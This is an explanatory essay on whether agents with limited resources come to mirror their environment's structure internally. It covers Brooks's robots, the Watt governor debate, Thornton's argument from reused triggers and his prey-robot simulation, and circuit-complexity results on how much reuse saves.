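# Should agents with limited resources be expected to mirror the structure of their environment inside themselves?

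## Why is it disputed that agents need internal models?

An internal model is a structure inside an agent that corresponds to part of the agent's surroundings and that the agent uses to guide its behaviour. An agent here is any system, natural or artificial, whose behaviour depends on its environment, such as a dog, a robot or a thermostat. Around 1990 several researchers who built or studied simple controllers argued that such models are unnecessary, and cognitive scientists, roboticists and philosophers have disagreed about it ever since. This dispute underlies the narrower question of whether a shortage of memory, parts or energy makes an agent more or less likely to have an internal model.

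When someone takes the lead off its hook, the family dog runs to the front door. The rattle of the lead is the external trigger of this behaviour, the situation in the environment that sets it off. The internal trigger is whatever in the dog's nervous system starts the run. *A No-Strings Representation Theory for Adaptive Researchers* (Thornton, 1997) defined both terms. The dog must fit many such behaviours into one brain, which has a finite number of cells and uses up food. A capacity limit is any bound of this kind on parts, connections, memory, energy or computation, or any penalty for using them.

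Suppose the dog walks in the dark from its basket in the study to the water bowl in the kitchen. It might do this with no knowledge of the house, by following a scent to the water. Or its brain might contain one part that responds to the study, one to the hall and one to the kitchen, with the hall's part linking the other two just as the hall links the rooms. The relations among these parts would then match the relations among the places they respond to. This match is mirroring, and if the dog uses it to find its way, the structure is an internal model. Nothing in the brain has to look like a house. Someone who sees only the nightly walk cannot tell whether the dog is using a model or following a scent, and much of the dispute stems from this difficulty.

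### Brooks's robots

When *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) appeared, the orthodox view was that thinking consists of operations on representations, internal states that stand for things outside. A robot designed on this view used its sensors to build a description of the room, made a plan from the description, and only then moved. Brooks proposed to do without the description. His robots were controlled by parallel layers, each linking sensing directly to action and producing a complete activity of its own. The layers interacted little, except that a higher layer could override the output of a lower one. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture.

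Allen, an early robot in the series, shows how it worked. It had wheels and a ring of twelve sonar sensors that measured the distance to surrounding objects. The lowest layer kept it from hitting things. If something was directly ahead, this layer stopped the wheels. It also treated each echo as a push away from the object that returned it, with nearer objects pushing harder, and turned the robot in the direction of the combined push. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until a person came close, then moved away. A second layer produced a random heading about every ten seconds. This made the robot wander, and it still swerved around chairs because the lowest layer kept running. The top layer picked out a distant spot and steered for it, overriding the random headings. Each new set of echoes replaced the previous one, and Allen never assembled a map of the room.

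Brooks reported that robots of this kind ran without supervision in ordinary offices. He concluded that, at least at simple levels of intelligence, explicit models of the world "get in the way". A detailed model takes time to build, and someone may move a chair before it is finished. An error in the model also affects every part of the robot that relies on it. A robot that can sense the room again has little need to remember it, because sensing gives it current information.

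The paper's title makes it sound clearer than it is how much this argument denies. Allen had many wires whose signals rose and fell with the nearness of obstacles, and if such covariation is enough for representation, Allen had plenty of it. The top layer also had to correct for the detours that the lowest layer forced on it, which seems to require some record of where the distant spot lay. Brooks later said that critics had misread him. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his reply that he had rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals, but that there can be "representations which are partial models of the world". The remaining claim is that a central, general-purpose description of the world takes more of a robot's resources than its benefits justify.

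The approach later had mixed results. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) credit it with insect-level intelligence but judge that it then stalled, partly because each added layer makes the whole system harder to engineer. They favour internal representations, so they are judging a rival approach. The stall is also weak evidence for internal representations, since they grant that the builders of explicit world models ran into much the same difficulty.

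### The steam governor

Tim van Gelder, a philosopher then at Indiana University, made a more general case in his report *What might cognition be if not computation?* (1992). His argument centers on a much older machine, the centrifugal governor, usually credited to James Watt. Wheeler's *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* (1993) describes the device and the argument in detail.

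A steam engine that drives spinning machinery has to turn its flywheel at a constant speed, although the load and the boiler pressure keep changing. A governor regulates the speed. It is a vertical spindle that turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the flywheel speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the pistons and the engine slows. When the flywheel drops below the right speed, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

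Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with a computational governor that would do the same job. The computational one would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the required change in pressure and the matching valve adjustment, adjust the valve, and start again. Its components would exchange states that represent speed or pressure. Watt's governor doesn't work in separate steps. As the flywheel speeds up, the arms rise and the valve closes, continuously and at the same time. Wheeler argues that even a simpler computational governor would have to measure, compute and then act to count as computational, in reply to the possible objection that van Gelder made his version needlessly elaborate.

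The obvious objection is that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, since the one depends on the other. Van Gelder had two replies. First, the angle also controls the speed, by way of the valve, so the two do not stand in the one-way relation of an effect that indicates its cause. Second, the neat correlation between angle and speed holds only while the engine runs steadily. The equation for the arms, in the simplified form that van Gelder used, makes this second reply exact:

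d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms, and n and r are constants for the gearing and for friction at the hinges. The first term on the right is the outward push from the spin, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction. When the arms are raised and at rest relative to the spindle, the left side and the friction term are both zero, so cos θ = g/(l n² ω²). Once the engine turns fast enough to lift the arms, each steady speed therefore has its own angle. This rule fails while the arms are moving, when the same speed can occur with many different angles. The arms move just after the load or the pressure has changed, which is when the governor matters most.

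Van Gelder himself described the device in terms of dynamical coupling, in which two systems affect each other continuously, so that the state of each determines how the other changes. Engine speed is a parameter in the equation for the arms, and the arm angle, through the valve, is a parameter in the equation for the engine. He thought that "standing for" is too simple a relation to capture this, and that the same might be true of people and animals, which also interact constantly with changing surroundings.

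Neither reply seems decisive. Many things that everyone calls representations affect what they represent. A published opinion poll, for example, can shift the vote it measures. An indicator can also lag, as a bathroom scale does when its needle swings before settling, and still indicate weight. The valve responds to engine speed only through the arms, which is a good reason to say that the arms stand in for speed. Critics including Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, rejected van Gelder's reading of the governor. Differential equations describe the machine well, but this does not settle the matter either. Wheeler, who was sympathetic to van Gelder, conceded that this argument depends on the claim that the governor has no representations, so it cannot help establish that claim.

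Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, described the governor using active inference, a theory on which a system acts to reduce the mismatch between what it senses and what a model predicts. As their title suggests, the predictions may belong to the person describing the machine. If even a spindle with two balls can be described this way, then being able to describe an agent as if it had a model is little evidence of what is inside it. Later philosophers have therefore proposed stricter criteria for having a model.

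The governor does show that a controller can work well without a separate step in which it uses a description of what it controls. But the governor has only one task, and it is always in mechanical contact with the quantity it regulates.

### Tasks that depend on what is absent or abstract

Clark and Toribio (1994) based their answer on this limitation in *Doing without representing?*. They granted that an agent can steer around a chair or hold a steady speed without representing anything, but argued that two other groups of tasks are "representation-hungry".

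In one group of tasks, success depends on something that is absent, does not exist yet or never will. For example, someone in an office might give a caller directions to a house across town. No light or sound from the streets reaches the speaker, so whatever keeps the directions correct must already be inside the speaker. In the other group, success depends on an abstract property that has no single physical mark. Suppose a person has to pick out the valuable things in a room, which are a stamp, a violin and a ring. They share no shape, colour or smell that a sensor could respond to. To treat them alike, the person needs an internal state that all three cause despite their differences, and that a worthless copy of the violin does not cause. It is natural to say that this state stands for value.

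This argument is compatible with much of what Brooks and van Gelder claim, since their examples all concern things that are present and have an obvious physical signature. But those examples may not generalise far, because much of what people do, and at least some of what animals do, is representation-hungry. Marstaller and colleagues use a similar idea to define representation as the information about the environment that an agent's internal states carry beyond what its sensors hold at that moment. By this definition, a digital camera has no representations, since its contents simply repeat what came in through the lens, and Allen's lowest layer would have almost none.

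Some philosophers who reject representations reply that nobody has shown that their kind of explanation can't cover such tasks. The argument also doesn't show that agents must mirror much of their environment, because a task can be representation-hungry and yet need very little internal structure. The person in the office needs something inside that carries information about the route, but a memorised list of turns would do instead of a map. The list mirrors only the order of the junctions along one route, so it is useless once roadworks close the second street.

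### Roitblat's minimal notion

By this point the two sides often meant different things by "representation". Herbert Roitblat, who studied animal memory, defined the term broadly in *The meaning of representation in animal memory* (1982), as a remnant of previous experience that allows the experience to affect later behaviour. He repeated the idea in 1994, in a passage that Thornton quotes, arguing that if experience at one time is to affect behaviour at another, something in the organism must have changed, and that such changes are representations. They need not resemble words or symbols, and Roitblat saw no compelling reason to think that they do.

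On this definition, the dog that has learned what the rattle of the lead means has a representation, whatever form the change in its brain takes, and so does any other agent that learns. The definition may even be too broad. The governor's arms have inertia, so their angle at any instant depends partly on how fast the engine was running shortly before, and on a loose reading this too is a remnant of experience that affects later behaviour. If so, hardly anyone could deny that agents have representations, and Brooks and van Gelder must have been denying something more specific.

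Roitblat (1982) also lists what one must specify to describe a representational system, and the list is more demanding than the minimal definition. For the dog's knowledge of the house, the domain is the range of situations covered, such as those on the ground floor. The content is the set of features the system preserves, perhaps which rooms adjoin but not the colour of their walls. The code is the rule that relates features of the representation to features of the house, the medium is the nerve cells that hold it, and the dynamics are how it changes over time, for instance after someone blocks a doorway. Two dogs could both satisfy the minimal definition and differ in all five respects. One might store a separate reflex for each doorway without mirroring the layout of the house, while the other mirrors it because its stored changes are connected in the same way as the rooms.

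Roitblat's definition thus implies that agents that learn have representations, largely because it requires so little of a representation, but it leaves open how those representations are arranged. Limited capacity might make an arrangement that mirrors the environment either more or less likely. Brooks objected to models partly because they use many resources, and on that view an agent with few resources should be the least likely to keep one. Thornton concluded the opposite, that an agent which saves resources by using the same internal parts for several behaviours will thereby copy the structure of its surroundings. A dog with a small brain may be unable to store a layout of the house, or it may be able to manage all its errands only because they share one. It remains open whether scarce resources alone give any reason to expect internal models.

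## How does the argument from reused triggers run?

Thornton's argument concerns environments in which some external triggers contain others as parts. He held that equipping an agent for such an environment takes the fewest resources when its internal triggers are built out of one another in the same arrangement. He called this view neo-representationalism. His publication list, *Papers*, includes a four-page version of the argument that appeared in the *AISB Quarterly* in 1996.

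His example is an animal that attacks when it meets a small mammal and freezes when it meets a large one. When it meets both together it flees, because they may be a family group, and the large mammal may then be very aggressive. The external trigger for fleeing therefore consists of the external triggers for attacking and freezing, and the internal trigger that starts the flight has to respond to both. The animal could have extra parts for recognising small and large mammals, which it uses only for fleeing. Trigger reuse means building the trigger of one behaviour from parts that already serve others. Here, the internal trigger for fleeing could use the parts that already start attacking and freezing, which would make the extra parts unnecessary.

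Thornton gave the argument in a few paragraphs of prose. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Every behaviour that is not random or spontaneous has an external trigger in the environment and an internal trigger in the agent.
2. Some external triggers consist of others, as the family group consists of a small mammal and a large one.
3. An agent that responds correctly to such a composite situation needs internal parts that do the work of the triggers for its components. It can have duplicates of those triggers or reuse the originals.
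4. Reuse takes fewer internal resources than duplication.
5. Internal resources are usually scarce, so agents will tend to reuse triggers wherever the environment makes this possible.
6. Reuse works only if the connections inside the agent follow the composition of the situations outside. The trigger for fleeing has to draw on those for attacking and freezing, and not on the one for drinking.

Conclusion: agents with scarce resources in a structured environment will tend to contain internal triggers whose relations mirror the relations among their external triggers.

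This conclusion supplies the arrangement that Roitblat's definition left open, and a reason to expect it.

The fifth step is a claim about what the processes that create agents tend to produce. In a footnote, Thornton attributes the wiring to these processes, such as design, learning or evolution, rather than to the agent. An engineer who is short of memory can see the saving and make the connection. Evolution cannot look ahead, so a mutation must first happen to link fleeing to the existing triggers, and the saving must then be large enough to affect survival or reproduction. Thornton says only that scarcity holds in most contexts.

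The third step works only if the composite situation has no simple mark of its own, an assumption he doesn't mention. Suppose mothers with young give off a distinctive scent. An animal that fled from the scent would respond correctly to family groups without registering the small mammal or the large one, and it would have nothing to reuse. The fourth step includes what reuse saves but leaves out what it adds, such as new connections, so reuse may or may not produce a net saving.

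### A pattern of dependence

Thornton retold the example with a soldier who attacks isolated infantry, freezes in front of a tank, and flees from an ambush that includes both. His diagram labels the ambush, the tanks and the infantry as well as the soldier's three behaviours, but the internal model itself has only one node for fleeing, joined to one for freezing and one for attacking, just as the ambush includes tanks and infantry. The model preserves only which situations contain which others, and omits details such as the colour of the tank or where the infantry are hiding. Thornton rejected the idea that the soldier's head would contain a small caricature of the scene.

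The same model fits the animal. Three nodes joined in this way could be about soldiers or mammals, depending on what in the environment sets off the two lower nodes. Anyone who looks for mirroring in a real agent therefore has to check what each part responds to as well as how the parts connect.

Thornton also doesn't say what stops conflicting behaviours from starting together. An internal trigger, by definition, starts its behaviour. If a tank and infantry appear together, the triggers for freezing and attacking are both active, so the soldier should freeze, attack and flee at once. One solution is to separate recognition from action. The behaviours would then share a detector, an internal part that responds to one environmental phenomenon whether or not it starts a behaviour by itself.

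### Triggers as stand-ins

In Thornton's arrangement, the trigger for fleeing needs no direct input from the senses. It can take its inputs from the lower triggers, for freezing and attacking, which he called "stand-ins" for the external phenomena, here the tank and the infantry. If a large truck set off the freezing trigger while infantry were nearby, the soldier would flee from an ambush that did not exist. This possibility of error is one reason to call the lower triggers representations, since a mere effect of the truck could not be wrong.

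Inman Harvey, who worked in the same school at the University of Sussex, had already objected to talk of this kind in *Untimed and Misrepresented* (1992). He held that a symbol represents something only when somebody uses it to represent that thing to somebody. He put this as "P is used by Q to represent R to S", and he wanted anyone who spoke of representations to say who Q and S were. Inside a network, the only candidates are parts of the network. But an observer can usually divide a network into parts in many ways that are about equally good, so he thought an internal representation makes sense only relative to a division that the observer has chosen.

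Thornton took the objection to be that an agent cannot use a part of itself as if it were an external object. He replied that people regularly do so, for instance when they position their feet with their hands. This reply misses most of the objection, because a foot moved by hand does not represent anything, and Harvey allowed that one module of a network could represent something to another.

The argument from trigger reuse offers a better answer. P is the activity of the freezing trigger, R is the tank, S is the trigger for fleeing, and Q is whatever part of the agent passes the activity on. The division into parts is not arbitrary either, because each trigger starts an observable behaviour. But this answer depends on the triggers being separable. If freezing and attacking both depended on the same thousand cells in different patterns of activity, there might again be many ways to divide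 them. Harvey himself thought that experiments were needed to find out whether talk of representations is useful for a given system.

### The conditions on the prediction

Thornton's prediction for animals applies only if their internal resources are limited and the evolutionary, learning or developmental process that produces them allows trigger reuse. For artificial agents, he instead recommended using internal representations of this type whenever resources are scarce and the environment is structured. The difference makes sense, since an engineer can connect the triggers directly, while an animal has the shared wiring only if some process happens to produce it.

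The argument requires a structured environment for animals too, although Thornton did not repeat that condition there. An animal whose external triggers have no parts in common has nothing to reuse, however small its brain. The argument also applies only to structure that the animal responds to. If none of its responses depend on whether two mammals are related, the argument gives no reason to expect it to mirror that relation internally.

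The prediction is difficult to refute because it applies only if the process that shapes the agent can reach the shared design. If biologists found an animal with very few nerve cells and a separate trigger for every behaviour, a defender of the theory could say that evolution had been unable to reach that design. Testing the prediction therefore requires independent evidence of what the process can reach. In a simulation, for example, researchers could first check that the learning method finds shared triggers in at least some conditions, and then vary the agent's resources.

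Besides efficiency, the argument assumes that the external triggers overlap, that sharing takes fewer resources than duplication, and that some process can find the shared design. Thornton wrote that the theory makes no assumptions beyond the one about efficiency, but his condition for animals shows that he accepts the need for a process that can find the shared design. The theory does not depend on any particular mechanism, so the triggers could be nerve cells, wheels and levers, or lines of code.

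### The prey robot

Thornton (1995), in *Brave Mobots Use Representation*, had earlier described a simulated agent that develops layers of detectors. ("Mobot" is short for mobile robot.) The agent is the prey of a larger predator in a flat rectangular arena. It has two wheels and one sensor that points straight ahead. The sensor returns 0 if nothing is in its path and otherwise a value, at most 1, that rises as the object gets closer. The prey also remembers the previous reading.

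The predator turns to face the prey and then advances. If the predator advances at a steady pace and the prey is facing it, the predator swerves away at the last moment. If the predator accelerates, it keeps going and destroys the prey, whichever way the prey is facing. The prey's goal is to survive while moving as little as possible, so it should turn towards a steady predator and stand still, but flee from an accelerating one.

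No single reading is enough to tell the two apart. In Thornton's printed samples, one stretch of a steady approach runs 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, and one stretch from the later phase with accelerating attacks runs 0.62, 0.66, 0.72. Both end at the same value. If p(t) is the reading at time t, the rate of approach is

d(t) = p(t) − p(t−1)

and the acceleration is the change in that rate:

a(t) = d(t) − d(t−1) = p(t) − 2p(t−1) + p(t−2)

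In the steady stretch, the rate stays at 0.01, so the acceleration is zero. In the other stretch, the rate rises from 0.04 to 0.06, so the acceleration is 0.02.

Thornton first tried two standard learning methods. C4.5 learns a decision tree, which is a branching series of tests on the inputs. Backpropagation trains a network of simple units by adjusting the strengths of their connections to reduce errors. He trained each method on 1,000 examples that paired the current and previous readings with the correct wheel movements. He then measured the error on 1,000 other cases and ran the trained prey for 2,000 time steps, during which the predator made 12 accelerating attacks. With C4.5, the average error was 0.209 and the prey died 12 times. With backpropagation, the error was much larger, at 0.670, but the prey died only 8 times. The error was probably a poor guide to survival because it covered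 all moments, including the many without an accelerating attack. Varying the network's middle layer from 3 to 30 units made little difference.

His explanation was that the prey has to learn a relation among readings, while standard methods are better at learning which particular values go together. In the notation of the 1995 report, a learner can predict a value from another value, using P(x = v | y = w), or from a relation, using P(x = v | g(X) = u), where X is the whole set of inputs and g measures the relation. To use a relation, the learner must first find g among infinitely many candidates. Thornton and Andy Clark later expanded this into a general account of regularities that are hard to learn. In *Truth-from-Trash Learning and the Mobot Footballer*, Thornton (1999) explained that methods such as C4.5 and backpropagation draw boundaries around inputs that call for the same action,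 which works only if those inputs lie close together. A programmer could make the task easy by giving the prey a sensor for acceleration, but Thornton called such devices "magic sensors" and warned that simulations using them can mislead.

Another, simpler explanation for the poor results is that the standard methods received only two successive readings, while the formula for acceleration needs three. Two readings give the predator's distance and speed, from which a learner can at best guess whether it is accelerating. To show that the task was not too complex, Thornton built a network by hand that measured the rate of approach, stored the previous rate, and compared the two. The learning method he used next also stored earlier results at each level. Both had information that the standard methods lacked, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether layers of representations are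 needed.

### How the layers formed

Thornton called his learning method explicitation. It requires no examples of correct behaviour and alternates between two steps. In the first step, nodes compete to respond to each input, and the node that matches best moves a little closer to it. Over time the nodes settle on pairs of readings that occur often, such as 0.63 followed by 0.64. In the second step, the program looks for pairs that form a series in which each value changes by a constant amount, such as (0.63, 0.64), (0.70, 0.71) and (0.77, 0.78), where both values rise by 0.07 each time. For each series, the program adds a variable that measures where the current input falls along it, and also stores the variable's previous value. It then treats the new variables as inputs and repeats both steps.

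The simulation alternated this learning with evolution. At first the prey had only direct connections between its sensor and its wheels, and the predator attacked only at steady paces. Whenever the predator destroyed a prey, a slightly mutated copy replaced it. Eventually a prey appeared that rotated until it sensed the predator and then stopped, because the sensor's signal inhibited both motors. This prey always faced its attacker, so it lived long enough to learn.

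Learning produced 33 first-level nodes, each responding to a frequent pair of readings. Because the predator had a slow pace and a fast one, these pairs formed two series, and the program added a variable for each pace. The predator then began to mix steady attacks with accelerating ones. A second round of learning, applied to these two variables, added another layer of nodes and then three variables for accelerating, steady and decelerating approaches.

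Evolution then resumed, and mutations could now connect any node to the motors. After many deaths, a prey appeared in which the sensor still inhibited the motors but the variable for accelerating approaches excited them. It stood still when an attacker approached at a steady speed and jumped away when one accelerated, and the simulation ended.

Thornton argued that this network contains representations, although it is nothing like a detailed model of the world. No single reading contains the value for an accelerating approach, so the network derives it, and it uses its values at each level as stand-ins for features of the environment. The network also mirrors some of the environment's structure, since an accelerating approach goes from slow to fast and its detector depends on the detectors for slow and fast approaches.

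However, the slow and fast detectors never start a behaviour, since neither connects directly to the wheels. The prey therefore has detectors built from other detectors, but its flight does not reuse the trigger of another behaviour, as the soldier's does. The layers also did not come from a need to save parts. Thornton designed the method to build them, and it keeps adding nodes, with no penalty for each one, until it finds no more regularities. The final prey has detectors for steady and decelerating approaches that its wiring for flight does not use. With three stored readings, a single unit with weights of 1, −2 and 1 could measure acceleration directly, without separate detectors for slow and fast approaches. A strict limit on parts might well have favoured that design. Thornton never varied the prey's capacity, so his results cannot show whether scarcity would have kept or removed the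 layers.

The final prey's performance is also hard to judge, because Thornton illustrates its behaviour but reports no error or number of deaths to compare with those of C4.5 and backpropagation. He considers the scripted predator the most serious weakness, since learning fails if the predator does not change its behaviour on cue. He also calls the one-step memory ad hoc and the preference for constant differences weakly motivated. He does not explain how a prey whose only defence is to stand still survives accelerating attacks long enough to learn about them.

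The abstract of the 1995 report calls the model a clear illustration of how learning may form representations. The abstract of the 1997 journal version, *Brave mobots use representation*, says more cautiously that simple learning may produce "structures which can be given a representational interpretation". The simulation supports that weaker claim, which contains nothing about limited resources.

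## When does reuse save resources, and must the result match the environment?

Thornton claimed that reuse saves resources but did not work out how much. Suppose a detector for tanks or for infantry takes 10 units of a scarce resource, such as nerve cells or memory, and a part that joins two signals takes 1. The soldier who attacks infantry, freezes in front of a tank and flees from an ambush needs one detector for attacking and one for freezing. Without reuse, fleeing needs a second copy of each detector as well as a joining part, so the three behaviours use 10 + 10 + 21 = 41 units. If fleeing uses the existing detectors, it adds only the joining part, and the total is 21.

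The saving grows with the repertoire, which is the set of behaviours an agent has. Suppose an agent has a behaviour for each of ten elements, such as tanks, infantry and artillery, and another for each of the 45 pairs that these elements can form. Without reuse, the detectors and joining parts cost 100 + 45 × 21 = 1,045. With reuse they cost 100 + 45 = 145. For n elements and m pairs, with a detector cost of D and a joining cost of J, the totals are:

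Without reuse: nD + m(2D + J)

With reuse: nD + mJ

The difference is 2Dm, so each additional pair saves the resources needed for two detectors, but this leaves out the wiring. A private detector can sit next to the part that uses it, while a shared one may be far away and need a long link. If each long link requires w resources, the saving falls to 2m(D − w), and it disappears once a link needs as many resources as a detector. For example, an animal might do better with a second light-sensitive cell on its tail than with a nerve fibre running back from the one on its head.

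### When a single cue is cheaper

Reuse also depends on what else the agent has to do. Suppose the soldier never has to respond to a lone tank or to infantry without a tank, and only has to flee from ambushes. Building the trigger from parts costs 21. If every ambush in the region begins with a whistle, a detector for the whistle costs 10 and works just as well. Like the animal that flees from a scent, this soldier has nothing to reuse, and nothing inside him mirrors the composition of an ambush. Other behaviours in the repertoire change the comparison:

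| Behaviours the soldier already has | Cost of adding flight, using parts | Cost of adding flight, using the whistle |
|---|---|---|
| Neither freezing nor attacking | 21 | 10 |
| Freezing only | 11 | 10 |
| Freezing and attacking | 1 | 10 |

The agent therefore copies only as much of the environment as its repertoire requires. Counting parts also ignores reliability. For example, a soldier whose simple detector relies on the enemy's whistling stays where he is if the whistling stops.

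An agent may nevertheless gain from having detectors for elements that never trigger a behaviour by themselves. Suppose that, with the same ten elements, the agent responds only to pairs, and each pair has its own cue that takes 10 units of resources to detect. For five pairs with no element in common, the cues take 50 units and the design built from parts takes 105. For all 45 pairs, the cues take 450 and the parts 145. The parts take fewer units once there are at least twelve pairs. The saving therefore depends on how often the same elements recur in the situations that the agent has to tell apart.

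### What the soldier reuses

Thornton did not specify what keeps the soldier from also freezing and attacking during an ambush. The two ways to resolve this conflict lead to different internal structures.

The triggers might respond to any tank and any infantry, with fleeing suppressing the other two behaviours. If each suppressing link uses 1 unit of resources, the two links add 2 to each total. The soldier needs them with or without reuse, because giving fleeing its own tank detector wouldn't stop the freezing trigger from responding. The totals become 43 without reuse and 23 with it, so reuse still saves 20.

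Alternatively, the tank trigger might respond only to a tank alone, and the infantry trigger only to infantry alone. Thornton's wording is ambiguous, since his soldier attacks "isolated infantry" but his diagram labels the trigger simply as infantry. If the infantry must be isolated, the external trigger for attacking is not part of an ambush, because infantry with a tank beside it is not alone. The agent can still share lower-level parts. It needs one detector for tanks, one for infantry, and three joining parts that respond to a tank without infantry, infantry without a tank, and both together. Total resource use is again 23, compared with 63 if each of the three triggers had its own pair of detectors.

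The second design saves more, but its structure differs from Thornton's diagram. The trigger for fleeing no longer depends on the triggers for freezing and attacking. All three triggers are at the same level, above two detectors that don't start any behaviour themselves. The internal parts still mirror the environment, but the match is between detectors and the things they respond to, whereas Thornton described a match between triggers and triggers.

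Both designs use 23 units of resources, and the two soldiers would behave identically in every situation. Disabling the freezing trigger while leaving the tank detector intact would stop only the first soldier from fleeing. The version with separate detectors seems better for the theory, because it removes the conflict and keeps the saving. But it makes the prediction harder to check, since we can no longer tell from a list of the agent's behaviours which internal parts to expect.

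### A shared part that matches no trigger

Thornton wrote that reuse "necessarily" replicates the relevant external structure. Logic circuits are a good test of this claim because mathematicians can count their parts exactly. A logic gate receives signals that are either on or off and produces one such signal. A NAND gate's output is off only when both its inputs are on.

Consider a museum guard who stops anyone with a uniform but no badge, or a badge but no uniform. Staff have both and visitors have neither, so the guard lets them pass. This rule is an exclusive-or, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Four NAND gates are enough to compute it:

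1. Gate 1 receives the signals for uniform and badge.
2. Gate 2 receives the uniform signal and the output of gate 1.
3. Gate 3 receives the badge signal and the output of gate 1.
4. Gate 4 receives the outputs of gates 2 and 3, and starts the behaviour.

| Uniform | Badge | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 4: stop the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | On | On | On | Off |
| No | Yes | On | On | Off | On |
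| Yes | No | On | Off | On | On |
| Yes | Yes | Off | On | On | Off |

Gate 1 is the shared part, since gates 2 and 3 both use its output. It is on for visitors and both kinds of suspicious person, and off for staff. The guard has no single response to this mixed group. The gate still cannot be eliminated, because three NAND gates are too few to compute exclusive-or.

Thornton's claim was about the structure of the external triggers, and gate 1 corresponds to none of them. A defender of the theory could reply that gate 1 separates staff from everyone else, and staff are indeed a real category. But every gate in every circuit separates some situations from others, so counting any such division as a match would guarantee mirroring and make the prediction uninformative.

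Whether it is present also depends on which parts the builder has. Suppose the builder has AND and OR gates and can invert a signal without using an extra gate. Three gates are then enough, and they can be arranged in at least two ways. The first has a gate for "uniform or badge", a gate for "uniform and badge", and a third that is on when the first is on and the second is off. The other has a gate for "uniform without badge", a gate for "badge without uniform", and a third that is on when either of these is on. Both arrangements use the same number of gates, but only the second has a part for each kind of suspicious person.

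### Many equally cheap designs

The number of equally small designs increases with the number of inputs. The parity, or exclusive-or, of n inputs is on when an odd number of them are on. Schnorr proved that the smallest circuit for it has exactly 3(n − 1) gates, if each gate has two inputs and inversion is free. *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits* (2015) sets out the proof, which removes one input at a time. If an input fed only one gate, together with some other input, then some setting of the other input would fix that gate's output, and the circuit's output would no longer depend on the first input. But parity always depends on every input, so the first input must feed a second gate. For a similar reason, the first gate cannot be the final one and must feed another gate. Fixing the input at a constant value therefore makes at least three gates unnecessary and leaves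 a circuit for one fewer input. Repeating this until one input remains gives the total.

The theorem gives only the size of the smallest circuits. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025) determined their shape in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, extending an earlier result by Kombarov that counted inverters as gates. They proved that every smallest circuit is a tree of n − 1 blocks, each computing the exclusive-or of two signals or its opposite. The tree can have any shape in which each block joins two signals.

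Suppose an agent acts when an odd number of four lamps are lit, two in the kitchen and two in the hall. The smallest circuits that can do this have nine gates. One combines the two kitchen lamps, then the two hall lamps, and then the two results, so it has a part for each room. Another pairs each kitchen lamp with a hall lamp. A third adds the lamps one by one. There are 15 such ways to group the four inputs, and only one has a separate part for each room. Since all 15 use nine gates, a limit on gates does not favor the one that matches the rooms.

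When an agent has more behaviours, one grouping can need fewer gates than the others. If the agent also has one behaviour for an odd number of lit lamps in the kitchen and another for an odd number in the hall, the grouping by room already computes both results, while every other grouping needs extra gates. This supports a weaker version of Thornton's conclusion, in which limited resources favour internal parts that match distinctions the agent's various behaviours depend on. A single behaviour, however complicated, may leave the internal arrangement largely undetermined.

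We can rarely tell what the design that uses the fewest resources looks like. Carmosino and colleagues list several functions for which mathematicians have proved lower bounds on the number of gates needed, and parity is the only one for which they know both the exact minimum and what the smallest circuits look like. An argument that a limited agent will mirror its environment because doing so uses the fewest resources therefore relies on a premise that we usually can't check.

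### Formulas and circuits

Complexity theory makes the difference between duplicating and reusing parts precise by comparing formulas with circuits. In a circuit, one gate's output can go to any number of other gates. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one place, so it has to recompute an intermediate result every time it needs it. *Formulas vs. Circuits for Small Distance Connectivity* (Rossman, 2013) describes the simplest way to turn a circuit into a formula, which is to replace each shared part with separate copies until the diagram becomes a tree. The soldier whose behaviours all have their own detectors resembles a formula, although a formula can use its original inputs any number of times.

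On some tasks, such as checking whether any of several dangers is present, reuse saves no gates. The smallest circuit for that check uses each input and each gate's output once, so it is already a formula. Reuse saves many gates when computing parity. *Shrinkage under Random Projections, and Cubic Formula Lower Bounds for AC^0* (2020) cites a result by Khrapchenko which implies that a formula of AND, OR and NOT gates for the parity of n inputs must use those inputs at least n² times in all. With 16 inputs, the formula needs at least 255 two-input gates, while a circuit needs 45.

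Nobody has shown how much reuse can save in general. Rossman notes that many researchers believe some problems require formulas that grow faster than every fixed power of the size of the smallest circuit, but no one has proved this for any problem. He proved such a gap for formulas of restricted depth, where depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. The problem he studied was deciding whether a network of n points contains a path of at most k steps between two given points.

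This problem resembles a dog getting from the study to the kitchen when some of the doors may be closed. A circuit can first record which rooms are one open door apart. Two rooms are at most two doors apart if some third room is within one door of both, and repeating this step covers four doors, eight doors and so on. The circuit has a part for each pair of rooms at each stage, and many later parts use each result. For n rooms and paths of up to k doors, its size is at most proportional to kn³. Rossman showed that formulas of restricted depth must have size at least n raised to a power that grows with log k, for paths that are short compared with the network. In this case, reusing results makes the circuit much smaller and produces parts that correspond to relations among the rooms.

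Methods for fast matrix multiplication give smaller circuits, with a size of about kn^2.38, though their chains of gates are longer. These circuits still contain a result for every pair of rooms at the end of each stage, but within a stage they work with sums that combine many pairs and match nothing in particular in the house. For a large enough network, a stricter limit on parts would favour the design that mirrors the layout less closely, unless the agent also had to act quickly.

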